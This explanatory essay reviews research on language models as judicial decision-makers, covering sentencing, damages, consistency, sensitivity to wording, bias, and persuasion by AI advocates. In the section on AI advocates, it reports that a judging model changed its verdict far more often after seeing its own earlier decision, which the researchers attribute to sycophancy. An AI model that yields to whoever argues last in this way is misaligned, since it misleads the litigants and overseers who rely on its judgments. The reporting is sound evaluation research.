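When the law allows more than one outcome, researchers sometimes compare models' decisions with the average of many judges' decisions. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (Perry, Elyoseph and Solomon, 2026) compared the sentences given by GPT, Gemini and Claude with those given by 123 retired judges in two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. The models' sentences varied less than the judges' and were closer to the judges' average than the judges' own sentences were.

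The researchers acknowledge that nobody knows the correct sentence. They argue, however, that a model that beats the judges on this measure is closer to any plausible correct answer. This is partly right. If the judges' sentences are *x*₁ to *xₙ*, their average is *m* and the correct sentence is *t*, then

average of (*xᵢ* − *t*)² = (*m* − *t*)² + average of (*xᵢ* − *m*)².

The left side is the judges' typical squared error. On the right, the first term is the error in their average and the second is the spread among them. A model that always gave exactly the average sentence would have only the first term, so by this measure it could never do worse than the judges do on average. But if judges generally punish a crime too harshly, the model's sentences for that crime would always be too harsh as well.

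The guarantee also no longer holds if the model is only close to the judges' average. Suppose three judges give sentences of 4, 6 and 8 years, and a model gives 7. The judges' average is 6 years. Their sentences differ from it by 1.33 years on average, and the model's differs by only 1. But if the correct sentence is 4 years, the judges are wrong by 2 years on average and the model by 3.

An average is even less suitable as an answer key for a structured dispute. If half the judges awarded the dismissed employee $2,900 and the other half miscounted the years and awarded $3,600, the average would be $3,250, an amount that neither count produces.

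*Comparing AI and Human judges*, a pilot study using real criminal cases, found a strong correlation between the models' sentences and the courts'. Correlation is a weaker test than closeness to an average. It only measures whether the two sets of sentences rise and fall together, so a model that doubled every sentence the courts imposed would still have a perfect correlation with them.

### Awards with no formula

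Money awards can be as discretionary as prison sentences. The European Court of Human Rights may compensate people for suffering and humiliation when a state violates their rights, but it has no published formula for the amount. *How Much is a Human Right Worth?* (Pu, Gonzalez-Salzberg and colleagues, 2026) collected 14,575 of the court's judgments and tested how well various methods could predict the awards in the most recent 2,897. The models received the facts and the rights the court found the state had violated, but not the court's reasoning about compensation.

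| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| CatBoost, a statistical model trained on earlier awards | €9,881 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, with instructions to reason in steps | €10,782 |
| Always guessing the median of earlier awards | €11,006 |
| Always guessing zero | €11,713 |
| GPT-5.4, with instructions to reason in steps | €16,266 |
| GPT-5.4, without those instructions | €25,438 |

GPT-5.4 did worse on average than a method that ignores the case. A few very large awards inflate the average errors, but GPT-5.4's median error was also higher, at €4,800 or slightly more with either prompt, compared with €3,200 from always guessing the median award. About a third of the test cases ended with no award, and GPT-5.4 almost never recognized them.

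Some of the largest errors came from treating the award as a sum for each applicant. In a case with 90 applicants, Qwen3.5-Plus predicted €450,000, exactly €5,000 each, but the court awarded €12,500 in total. In another with 195 applicants, the model predicted €1.5 million and the court awarded €7,500. Multiplying by the number of applicants would be correct under a statute that set a fixed payment per person, but the court doesn't use that rule.

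The researchers also gave two AI systems the applicants' claims and the court's reasoning about compensation. This roughly halved the systems' average errors, to about €8,800, and they identified almost every case with no award. But the court's reasoning doesn't exist yet when someone asks for a verdict in a new case.

Pu and colleagues caution that several awards may be legally defensible on the same facts, so their test measures how closely a model follows the court's practice, not whether its awards are legally correct. In a human rights case, a model's award may therefore differ from the court's by €700 without being wrong, whereas in the severance case a computed answer key can prove that an award $700 too high is wrong.

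### When accuracy overstates skill

A model can also match a court's decisions often without understanding much about the cases. *How Statistically Predictable Were 2025/2026 Term Supreme Court Argued Case Outcomes?* (Feldman, 2026) reports that the US Supreme Court has historically ruled for the petitioner, the party that asked it to hear the case, at least 66% of the time. A program that always picked the petitioner would be right about two-thirds of the time without reading anything. A model that scored 70% would beat that program by only about 4 percentage points.

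In *Predicting the Court*, Stillwell and Harrington (2026) had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 forecast every case argued in the term that began in October 2025. The models predicted some aspects of the decisions surprisingly well, but much of their accuracy on individual justices' votes came from the court's usual ideological pattern. A model can predict many votes from which justices tend to vote together, without analyzing the legal question.

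This shortcut led the models to predict too many ideologically divided decisions, especially in politically prominent cases that the court resolved on narrow, technical grounds. The political subject of those cases was a poor predictor of the legal point that decided them.

A model can also predict votes much more accurately than winners. Suppose the court rules for the petitioner by 5 votes to 4, and a model predicts every vote correctly except one in the majority. It gets eight of the nine votes right, or 89%, but predicts the wrong winner.

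Accuracy is easier to interpret when a test has equal numbers of each outcome. In the full set of Chinese appeals that Yang and colleagues collected, the higher court upheld 89.3% of the original judgments, so a program that always answered "uphold" would be 89.3% accurate. They therefore built a test of 500 upheld and 500 reversed judgments, on which the same program would score 50%. The best system, which identified the disputed issues and searched for relevant law before predicting the result, scored about 67%. This is better evidence of legal skill than 89.3% on the full set, because the system had to distinguish sound judgments from unsound ones.

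## Does the same case get the same verdict twice?

A model does not always give the same case the same verdict. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme repeatedly asked three leading models of late 2024 the same questions about hard appeals, and the models changed their verdicts on between 11% and 50% of them. Newer models seem more consistent when the rule is clear, but nobody appears to have published a repeat of this test on 2026 models.

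People use the word "inconsistent" for three different problems. A model may be unstable, reaching different verdicts when asked the identical question again. It may change its verdict when the question is reworded without changing the facts or the law. Or two models may disagree about the same case. A model can have one of these problems without the others. For example, it might give the same verdict 20 times in a row, then switch when the user writes "no or yes" instead of "yes or no". Models can also contradict themselves across related questions, such as several questions about a single filing deadline.

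### The identical question, 20 times

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme took their 500 questions from the split appeals described earlier. They left out very short cases, which tend to depend on simple procedural points, and very long ones, which are hard to summarize. They had OpenAI's o1 write the summaries and told it to change the names and make both sides' arguments equally strong.

They then put each question to each model 20 times at temperature 0. The temperature setting controls how much chance affects each word choice, and 0 should in principle remove chance. They called a model unstable on a question if even one of its 20 verdicts differed.

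| Model | Unstable questions | Share | Verdicts matching the court's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 53 of 500 | 10.6% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 215 of 500 | 43.0% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 252 of 500 | 50.4% | 46.4% |

The researchers also tested o1 on 50 of the questions, although OpenAI fixes that model's temperature at 1. The model's answers were unstable on 14 of the 50, or 28%.

In these percentages, a question counts as unstable whether a model's verdicts split 19 to 1 or 10 to 10. If two people brought identical cases, they would get opposite verdicts about 10% of the time with the first split and 50% of the time with the second. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 had a disproportionate number of questions with stability just under 100%, so the risk to any one litigant was smaller than the table suggests. However, 20 runs can miss a rare change. A model that rules the other way 5% of the time has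 a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of giving 20 identical verdicts.

A legal expert read pairs of answers in which a model had ruled for opposite sides in the same case, and found no unsound analysis. The model had weighed the arguments differently in each answer. One case was about a restriction on commercial speech, which is lawful only if it is no more extensive than necessary. The models reached opposite verdicts because they sometimes found that the restriction met this test and sometimes found that it didn't.

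The researchers chose questions that had divided experienced judges, so the rates in the table are probably too high for structured disputes. But a change of verdict is more serious in a structured dispute, because at least one of the two verdicts must be wrong. In the severance case, for example, $2,900 and $3,600 can't both be right.

The best recent evidence on clear rules comes from the car-accident suit. Neither GPT-5 nor Gemini 3 Pro changed its verdict on any of the four legal questions, even though Posner and Saran had to run GPT-5 at temperature 1. This is encouraging, but a model that rules the other way about once in 17 runs could also give 50 identical answers to a question. GPT-4.1 was just as consistent, but it got every Wyoming case wrong.

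A model's overall score is a poor guide to whether it will give the same verdict twice. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) reports that small models got almost the same total score each time they repeated a multiple-choice test, but models with nearly equal scores differed greatly in how consistently they answered individual questions. Two models could each be right 80% of the time, one because it is always right on the same 80 cases out of 100 and always wrong on the other 20, and the other because it has an 80% chance of being right on every case. A court administrator couldn't tell them apart from their totals, but with the second model, any litigant could lose a good case by chance.

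### Why a model varies at temperature 0

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it scores every token that could come next. At temperature 0 it picks the token with the highest score, so identical scores would always produce identical text. In practice, the scores can differ very slightly between runs.

The differences start with rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a long addition can depend on its order. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. Starting with 1,000 + 4 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. Starting with 4 + 4 gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, but a model does an enormous number of these additions for every token.

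Rounding can explain the variation only if something also changes the order of the additions, because a computer that adds the same numbers in the same order makes the same rounding errors every time. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* demonstrates this by repeating one large multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics chip, with exactly the same result each time.

When the same case gets different scores on a commercial service, the usual cause is other people's requests. The server processes several users' requests together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the service is. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that the software splits long additions into different blocks for different batch sizes. This changes the rounding, so the same case can get slightly different scores at busy and quiet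 times.

Scores can also change when the server handles one request at a time. To save computation, many services store their calculations for the opening of a prompt and reuse them when the same opening appears again. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) tested this with requests sent one at a time and found that reuse could change the answer. With reuse switched off, the answers were identical, token for token. This could affect an LLM judge that receives the same statute at the start of every case.

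Such tiny differences usually don't change which token the model chooses. At temperature 0, they can do so only if the two best tokens are nearly tied. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured how much tokens' probabilities vary and found the variation negligible for probabilities close to 0 or 1, but significant between 0.2 and 0.8.

A single changed token can then redirect everything after it, since the model chooses each token based on the text so far. In the commercial-speech case, a model might be almost equally likely to start a sentence with "The restriction is broader" or "The restriction is reasonable", and the next few paragraphs will probably defend whichever it writes. Thinking Machines Lab sent 1,000 identical requests at temperature 0 and got 80 different replies, which all began with the same 102 tokens, according to msuiche in *the hidden math bug that makes ai unpredictable*.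 *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the problem is especially pronounced in reasoning models, because a small early difference can send a long chain of intermediate steps in another direction.

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme could not tell which of these causes explained their results, because the companies don't reveal how they run their models. Requests may also go to machines with different hardware. Over longer periods, a company may replace the model without changing its name, as *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out. Someone appealing a verdict six months later might then be unable to rerun the model that issued it.

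Engineers can remove the effect of batch size by making the software always add numbers in the same order, but this slows the service down. In one test in *LLM-42* (2026), adding a single request that needed a repeatable answer cut the speed of the whole batch by 56%. The paper suggests the slowdown may be why companies mostly use repeatable processing for debugging and not for live services.

Repeatable processing might be worth the extra resources for a court, but it wouldn't make a close decision any less arbitrary. If a model is almost evenly split between two opening words, fixing the order of the additions only ensures that the same rounding error decides the case every time. A slightly different description of the facts could still change the verdict.

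### The same question in different words

Jonathan Choi's *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* (2025) is probably the best-known test of how wording affects models' answers to legal questions. According to *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025), Choi had Claude 3.5 write 2,000 paraphrases of each of five disputes about the meaning of a contract, and found that the probabilities models gave to the two possible answers varied considerably with the wording. This held across several models and several ways of reading their output.

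Some of the paraphrases changed the wording substantially, so a model may occasionally have been right to treat them as different questions. A shift in probability also doesn't necessarily change the verdict. If a model's probability for "covered" falls from 90% to 60%, its verdict is still "covered".

Purushothama and colleagues counted actual changes of answer and controlled the wording more tightly. They used 138 short insurance disputes that each depended on how ordinary English speakers would understand a phrase. In one, a home policy covers damage from a sudden flow of water from an "internal source". A sculptor fills her bathtub with paint, the tub cracks, and the paint ruins her walls. The researchers asked 15 models whether the policyholder was covered, using nine versions of the question. Some versions only reversed "yes or no" or the order of two lettered options, while others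 asked whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement.

In 2,061 of the 2,070 combinations of a model and a dispute, the model gave both answers at least once across the nine versions. The count is so high partly because a single odd answer out of nine was enough, and one version asked whether the model disagreed that the person was not covered, a wording that confuses people too. GPT-4 gave the same judgment on at least seven of the nine versions in 125 of the 138 disputes. But even when the researchers dropped the four versions that most often produced odd answers, the remaining five agreed only 33% of the time.

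Three of the models gave the same answer to all 138 disputes when asked the plain yes-or-no question. Purushothama and colleagues compare such models to stopped clocks. Their verdicts are consistent, but a litigant could not rely on these models to consider the case.

Most of these models were small or had little training beyond the initial stage, in which a model learns to predict text. The researchers chose them because some judges and scholars had argued that this initial training makes models good guides to ordinary meaning. The results are therefore weaker evidence about current reasoning models. Purushothama and colleagues report that a 2026 follow-up by Petersen and others found GPT-5 relatively robust to rewording when it used reasoning, though its answers still didn't closely match people's judgments.

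Measuring the effect of wording also requires knowing how often a model's verdict changes when the prompt is identical. *JudgeSense* (2026) corrects for this in 25 models that grade other models' answers. If a model gives the same verdict 95% of the time when a prompt is repeated and 85% of the time when it is reworded, rewording lowers agreement by 10 percentage points. A model with scores of 70% and 67% would lose only 3 points to rewording but would be less reliable overall. *JudgeSense* found that rewording reduced agreement on all four of its tasks, but the effect met its threshold for practical importance on only two. Choi's results for 2,000 paraphrases would be easier to interpret alongside a similar figure for repeated, identical prompts.

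Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein (2026) conclude in *Generative Misinterpretation* that language models are not yet fit for use in judges' chambers. The evidence on wording gives some support to that view for questions of meaning, at least for older models. Both Choi and Purushothama and colleagues tested interpretation, not calculation. Their results suggest that rewording the severance statute might change how a model reads "complete year of service", but they don't show whether it would change the model's answer to 7 × $700 − $2,000.

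Whoever runs an LLM judge should settle the wording of the question before seeing any verdicts. Otherwise, someone who wants a certain result can keep rewording the question until the model gives it, a practice Purushothama and colleagues call "prompt shopping".

### When models disagree with each other

In Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's test, pairs of models agreed on 70% to 79% of verdicts. The models agreed with each other much more often than with the courts. A slant in the summaries could explain this, but the researchers suggest that similar training may also lead models to similar answers.

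We can use the same figures to calculate how often both models were wrong, if we count the court's decision as right. GPT-4o matched the court 53.9% of the time and Claude 3.5 matched it 52.9%, and they disagreed with each other 20.7% of the time. Each question had only two possible answers, so exactly one model was right whenever they disagreed. Both were therefore right about 43% of the time, and both were wrong about 36% of the time. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong only about 22% of the time (0.461 × 0.471).

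The three models tended to favor the same side, but the questions on which they were unstable overlapped much less. Most of these questions were unstable for only one model, though all three models were unstable on 24, compared with the 11 or 12 expected by chance.

Newer models also seem to give similar answers. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) found that models' answers to 25 questions about what is reasonable varied less than people's. Agreement between two models is therefore weaker evidence that they are right, though disagreement is still a useful warning that a case needs a closer look.

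### Does a majority vote help?

An obvious response to instability is to run the model several times and accept the most common verdict. If each run is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that a majority of *n* runs is right (for odd *n*) is

P = Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from *k* = (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*,

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* runs are right. With five runs and *p* = 0.7, there are three ways to win the vote:

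- Three runs are right: 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² = 0.309
- Four runs are right: 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 = 0.360
- All five are right: 0.7⁵ = 0.168

These add up to 0.837, so voting raises accuracy from 70% to about 84%. With 11 runs, it reaches 92%.

| Chance that one run is right | Majority of 5 is right | Majority of 11 is right |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| 70% | 84% | 92% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 30% | 16% | 8% |

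The last row shows the danger. If a model is usually wrong about a case, more votes make the wrong verdict more certain.

A model's test score also isn't necessarily the right value for *p*, because its chance of being right can vary from case to case. A model that scores 70% might always be right on 70 cases out of 100 and always wrong on the other 30, perhaps because those 30 involve a cap that the model fails to apply. Running it 11 times, or 1,000, would still give a score of 70%.

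Real models probably fall somewhere in between, and voting can still add little accuracy or even reduce it. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of being right on half of its cases and a 45% chance on the other half. Its average accuracy is again 70%. Taking the majority of five verdicts raises that only to 70.3%, because the gains on the easier cases barely outweigh the losses on the harder ones. Taking the majority of 11 lowers it to 68.3%.

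Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's results suggest that voting would have done little to improve accuracy in their test. Claude 3.5 gave the same verdict in all 20 runs on 447 of the 500 questions, so a vote among its runs could have affected only the other 53. Voting among different models is limited by the errors they share, as the 36% figure for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 shows.

Voting is more useful for reducing the role of luck. If a model favors one side in 70% of its runs, two people with identical cases get opposite verdicts 42% of the time from single runs, but only about 14% of the time from majority votes of 11 runs. A 6–5 vote also shows that the model has no settled answer and that a person should probably decide the case, though even an 11–0 vote may be wrong. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* similarly proposes having a model decline any question it can't answer consistently, though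 it calls the method inefficient. Accepting an answer only when two attempts agree applies the same idea with fewer runs.

In disputes about money, the result can depend on what the runs vote on. Take the version of the severance case in which the employer has already paid $5,000 and owes nothing more. Suppose 11 runs produce these awards:

| Award | Runs | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| $0 (correct) | 4 | Claim fails |
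| $600 (counts eight years) | 3 | Claim succeeds |
| $740 (ignores the cap) | 2 | Claim succeeds |
| $4,900 (leaves out the payment) | 2 | Claim succeeds |

The majority verdict is for the employee, 7–4, which is wrong. The most common amount is still the correct one, $0, because the seven mistaken runs made different mistakes and did not all arrive at the same figure. If all seven had ignored the cap, both results would have been wrong.

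## Can irrelevant details or better advocacy change the outcome?

Both can change the outcome. In published experiments, models have changed their decisions because of details as irrelevant as the prosecutor's savings, and the quality of the advocates has an even larger effect. When the strongest of four AI advocates argued against the weakest, it won between 63% and just over 90% of the time, depending on which model was judging. But nearly all of this evidence comes from cases that leave room for judgment, such as criminal sentencing and appeals that divided the court. The effects could be much smaller in rule-based disputes.

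### Changing one detail at a time

Researchers usually test for irrelevant influences with the counterfactual method, in which they keep the law and the relevant facts fixed, change one detail that shouldn't matter, and count how often the outcome changes. In the severance case, they might make the dismissed employee a woman instead of a man, which leaves the correct award at $2,900. Posner and Saran used this method, varying how sympathetic the defendant was, and found no effect on GPT-4o's decisions as a judge.

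The method only works if the detail is irrelevant. A defendant's occupation shouldn't normally affect a sentence, but in a bribery case it may be part of the offense. As in the tests of rewording, the outcome also has to change more often than it does when the identical prompt is repeated.

### 65 details in Chinese criminal cases

In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) applied the method to 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments. They chose 65 labels, which are details that shouldn't affect the sentence, such as the defendant's sex, the judge's religion or whether the court broadcast the trial online. The labels have 161 possible values in total, and combining each value with each judgment gives 177,100 versions of the facts, a collection the researchers call JudiFair. They excluded crimes for which the law makes a label relevant, then had 16 models sentence the defendants.

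They measured three things:

- **Inconsistency** is the share of cases in which changing the detail changes the sentence at all.
- **Bias** is a tendency for the change to go in one direction, for example towards longer sentences for women.
- **Imbalanced inaccuracy** means that the model's sentences are further from the real ones for one group than for another.

Suppose a court imposed a 36-month sentence. A model that gives 30 months if the defendant is a man and 42 if the defendant is a woman is biased, but it is equally inaccurate for both, because each sentence is six months off. A model that gives a man 36 months and a woman 42 is biased and also less accurate for women.

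At temperature 0, inconsistency ranged from 7.5% to 58.8% across 15 models, with a median of about 17%. These figures include random variation, because the measure doesn't subtract changes that would have happened even with identical prompts. At temperature 1, the range rose to between 28% and 84%, so chance can produce a lot of inconsistency.

Bias is more informative, because random changes tend to cancel out over many cases. To estimate it, Hu and colleagues fitted an equation for each label:

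ln(months + 1) = case effect + *α* × detail + random error.

The case effect absorbs everything that stays the same between versions of one case, so *α* measures the effect of the detail. A value of 0.10 means a sentence about 10% longer. The table shows some of the largest effects and how each would change a 36-month sentence.

| Model | Detail | *α* | 36 months becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Prosecutor has no savings, not a million yuan | −0.192 | 29.5 |
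| Nova Micro | Judge is non-binary, not male | −0.175 | 30.1 |
| Gemini Flash 1.5 | Defendant is from an ethnic minority, not Han | −0.126 | 31.6 |
| GLM 4 Flash | Defendant has no savings, not a million yuan | −0.118 | 31.9 |
| Gemini Flash 1.5 | Defendant is female, not male | +0.108 | 40.2 |
| Gemini Flash 1.5 | Judge has no savings, not a million yuan | +0.117 | 40.6 |

The researchers made 96 comparisons for each model at the 10% significance level, so about 10 should look significant by chance. They found between 12 and 39 per model, and concluded that 14 of the 15 models were systematically biased. They also found imbalanced inaccuracy in 14 of the 15.

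Hu and colleagues say the biases tend to mirror those of human judges, and give the lenient treatment of women as an example, but their detailed results are more mixed. GLM 4, Qwen2.5 72B and Phi 4 gave women slightly shorter sentences, while at least four other models, including Gemini Flash 1.5, gave them longer ones.

Some of the labels may also be relevant. Llama 3.1 8B gave sentences about 10% longer when a high court heard the case. More serious cases usually go to higher courts, so the model may have inferred that the crime was worse than the file suggested. Other labels, such as the prosecutor's savings, would never appear in a real judgment, so mentioning them at all could affect the sentence, whatever the label says.

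The biases are small compared with the models' general inaccuracy. The models' sentences differed from the courts' by about 65 months on average, so ordinary errors would affect a single defendant much more than a four-month bias would. A bias still matters across thousands of defendants because it consistently shifts the same group's sentences in the same direction.

More accurate models showed more bias, perhaps because they had learned the courts' habits along with the law. Newer models were no less biased, but all 16 were released between January 2024 and January 2025, and most were small or medium-sized models without reasoning. We therefore can't infer much from the study about the best models of late 2026.

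### Contests between AI advocates

A party's arguments should be able to affect the decision, unlike a judge's religion. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) tested how much the outcome depends on who writes the arguments. The work received press coverage in June 2026, when they presented an early version at a conference.

The researchers used 15 appeals on which the judges had split, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as advocates, writing arguments of up to 300 words for both sides of every case, for a total of 1,200. For each contest, the researchers randomly drew one argument per party, always from different advocates, and asked a model to decide the case. They ran 24,000 trials with 20 model judges, some of which were the same model at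 different reasoning levels.

Every advocate was equally likely to represent either party, so each would have won about half the time if the quality of the arguments did not affect the verdicts. With each of the 20 judges, the stronger advocate won more often than that, from 58% to 71% of the time averaged over all pairings. The table gives results for five of the judges.

| Judge | Stronger advocate wins, all pairings | Strongest beats weakest | Verdict changes if order is reversed | Verdict changes after a one-sided argument |
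|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro* | 61% | 67% | 11% | 7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 61% | 72% | 17% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | 73% | 18% | 11% |
| DeepSeek 3.1, chat version | 69% | 90% | 16% | 76% |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 59% | 63% | 58% | 82% |

*The last two columns are for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which replaced it. The first three rows use the higher reasoning setting tested.

If the stronger advocate wins 73% of the time, a party wins 73% of contests on average with that advocate and 27% against it. Swapping the two advocates therefore changes the party's chance of winning by 46 percentage points, so the effect on a litigant is larger than it appears from the win rate alone. With the DeepSeek judge, the change is about 79 points.

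A judge may also be little affected by the quality of the advocates because it can't tell good arguments from bad ones. This seems to be true of GPT-5-nano, which was among the least affected. Suttle and Lillis checked this by having each judge decide a case without arguments, then giving it an argument for the opposite side only. GPT-5-nano changed its verdict 82% of the time, compared with 7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini seems to have kept to its initial reading of the case, whereas GPT-5-nano accepted most unopposed arguments.

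The judges also responded to the order of the arguments, which has no legal significance. Reversing it changed GPT-5-nano's verdict in 58% of trials, slightly more often than if it had chosen at random. Gemini 3.1 Pro's verdict changed in 11% of trials, but this may be ordinary variation between runs. When shown no arguments, it gave its usual verdict 92% of the time, and two runs at that rate could disagree in up to 2 × 0.92 × 0.08 ≈ 15% of cases. The same calculation gives at most 6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose verdict changed in 18% of trials, so the order probably did affect it. Repeating the identical prompt with both arguments included would give a closer comparison.

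When the researchers included Claude Sonnet 4.5's own earlier decision in the conversation and then gave it the opposing argument, it changed its verdict 55% of the time instead of 11%. They attribute this to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user that models acquire when companies train them to be helpful. It would therefore be risky to show the losing party a draft decision and let only that party reply.

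### When should an argument change the verdict?

A judge who can't be persuaded has no reason to hold a hearing. Suttle and Lillis connect persuadability to the principle that a decision-maker must hear both sides. This principle protects the parties and helps the decision-maker get the answer right, because a good advocate may notice something the judge would have missed.

In the severance case, suppose a model is about to award $3,740 because it has ignored the cap on weekly pay. Persuasion works as it should if the employer's lawyer points out the cap and the model corrects the award to $2,900. Now suppose the employee's lawyer writes movingly that 7 years and 11 months is "eight years in all but name", and the model awards $3,600. The better writing has made the decision worse, because the statute counts only complete years. These cases can't be told apart by win rate, since both count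 as wins for the more convincing advocate.

Suttle and Lillis tried several ways to separate legal content from style. In one, they gave some advocates a summary of the real case's arguments, which should improve a weak advocate's content more than its style. When an advocate argued against itself, the version with the summary won more often in all eight comparisons, with win rates from 51% to 68%. Content therefore seems to matter, but the summary didn't come close to removing the gap between strong and weak advocates.

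Two law graduates also compared 180 pairs of arguments. Both preferred GPT-5.1's arguments overall, as the AI judges did. The AI judges consistently found GPT-4o's arguments the least persuasive, but neither graduate ranked them last. This suggests the AI judges were responding to something the graduates didn't value. However, the graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of the 180 pairs, so they aren't a reliable standard.

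The number of arguments may in itself have swayed some judges. The four Qwen set-ups favored whichever side made more separate arguments, while Gemini 3 Pro favored the side that made fewer. A party that knew which model would decide its case could add or drop arguments to suit that model, without making its legal position any stronger.

Suttle argues that a judge who is too easily persuaded gives a structural advantage to whoever can afford the best advocate, human or AI. Rich litigants already have this advantage in ordinary courts. Nobody knows whether AI judges would increase it, because the experiment had no human judges for comparison. The advantage might shrink if both parties could use the same good AI advocate, since the gap in these contests was between models rather than between rich and poor people.

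The choice of cases also matters here, because Suttle and Lillis deliberately picked hard questions with no agreed answer. They say they would expect a competent judge to answer a straightforward question correctly whatever the parties argued. That is reasonable, but their experiment didn't test it. Researchers could easily check this in a structured dispute by giving the weaker advocate the correct side and measuring how often the stronger one still wins.

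### Public anger and unpaid wages

Public opinion is a different kind of pressure because it comes from outside the case. In *LLM Safety in Judicial AI*, Xie, He and colleagues tested its effect on five models, using 10,000 Chinese labor judgments in disputes related to unpaid wages, mostly from 2019 and 2020. They removed the courts' reasoning and rulings and asked the models what the employer should pay. The models listed each payment without interest, and the researchers added them up.

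They then repeated the test with information from 309,642 comments on Douyin, a Chinese video platform. The models saw summary figures for five topics, not the comments themselves. For example, they saw the number of comments on workers' income and the share that were negative (80%). The table shows how much higher the models' awards were than the courts', on average.

| Model | Without opinion data | With opinion data |
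|---|---|---|
| farui-plus | 85% | 287% |
| ChatGLM-4-9B | 126% | 146% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 82% | 165% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52% | 78% |
| DeepSeek V2.5 | 40% | 48% |

If a court had awarded ¥10,000, the average for DeepSeek V2.5 would rise from about ¥14,000 to ¥14,800, and the average for farui-plus from ¥18,500 to ¥38,700.

The result for farui-plus depends heavily on one group of workers. Its overall figures are plain averages over nine occupational groups. In elementary occupations, which require the least skill, its awards went from 37% above the courts' to 1,568% above. Without that group, its average would have risen only from 91% to 127%. Among service and sales workers, its awards moved closer to the courts', from 416% above to 66% above.

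Xie and colleagues also report the error with opinion data divided by the error without it. This ratio reaches 560 for farui-plus, but even a modest change in the award can produce a large ratio when the model's original award was almost right. For example, if the court awarded ¥10,000 and opinion data raised the model's award from ¥10,010 to ¥12,000, the ratio would be 200, although the award rose by only about 20%.

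A more serious problem is that the researchers changed two things at once. In the first test, they told the models to decide strictly according to labor law. In the second, they replaced the prompt's original judicial context with the opinion data, so some of the increase may come from losing that context and not from the public's anger. To isolate the effect of opinion, they would have needed to add the data to the original prompt, and ideally to test a third version that added irrelevant figures of the same length.

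The models tested were older, several were small, and even without opinion data all of them awarded far more on average than the courts did. The experiment is still a useful warning about what goes into the prompt. An organization that uses an LLM judge can easily keep social media out of the file, but not the parties' own claims.

### Does a large demand raise the award?

A claim usually states a sum of money, and that number may influence the award even if nothing supports it, an effect called anchoring. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65, then estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The average guess was 25% among those who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65. The usual explanation is that people start from the number they have seen and adjust too little. Researchers have found the same effect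 in courtroom sentencing.

The closest evidence for models comes from a different task, grading texts. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models score 20 texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In one version of the prompt, they added a note saying that the text was a revision of an earlier attempt, and gave that attempt's score. They picked this score at random from below the pass mark, so it contained no information about the text's quality.

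Seven of the eight models gave lower scores when given the note. Claude Sonnet 4.5's average score fell by 0.71 points and GPT-4.1's by 0.41, while Llama 3.1 8B's barely changed. The lower scores also reduced the share of texts that passed, by 22 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 14 for GPT-4.1. Neither asking the model to reason step by step nor warning it to disregard the note reduced the fall in scores in the prompts where the researchers tried these measures.

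This may differ from anchoring in people, whose estimates in the wheel-of-fortune experiment changed with the number. When Kapetanovic and colleagues examined a few models closely, adding the note had a clear effect, but changing the score in it had little. The models may have been responding to the fact that an earlier reviewer had rejected the text. They weren't told that the score was random, so giving it weight wasn't entirely unreasonable.

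A demand in a legal claim could therefore have a larger or smaller effect than the scores in the grading experiment. A demand comes from someone who wants the money, so a model might discount it more than a reviewer's score. The grading experiment also used only low scores, so it's unclear whether a high number would raise an award. The human rights awards that Pu and colleagues studied don't settle this either, because the AI systems that saw the applicants' claims also saw the court's reasoning.

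Researchers could use the severance case as a simple test by giving a model the same file with a demand for $2,900, $5,000 or $50,000 and checking whether it awards $2,900 each time. The demand is not part of the calculation (7 × $700 − $2,000), but it could still influence the steps before the arithmetic, for example by making a model more likely to count the last 11 months as a complete year.

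## Can models calculate the amount a statute requires?

Models can usually calculate an amount from a few facts and a short statute, but they still make mistakes in most complete tax returns unless they can search the web. Xiao and Cai found that three of the smaller models of late 2026 came within about 10% of the correct tax in 87 to 91 of 96 short cases. Han, Takashima and colleagues report in *Law And Order* (2026) that GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5, working unaided, each got every line right on only about 40% of complete US returns.

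### The SARA test set

The 96 short cases come from SARA (Statutory Reasoning Assessment), a test set of 376 invented cases that Holzenberger and colleagues built from nine edited sections of the US tax code. In 276 of the SARA cases, the model only has to decide whether a statement follows from the facts and the law, such as whether a certain paragraph applies to a taxpayer in 2012. In the other 100, it has to calculate the exact tax a person owes, which is typically many thousands of dollars.

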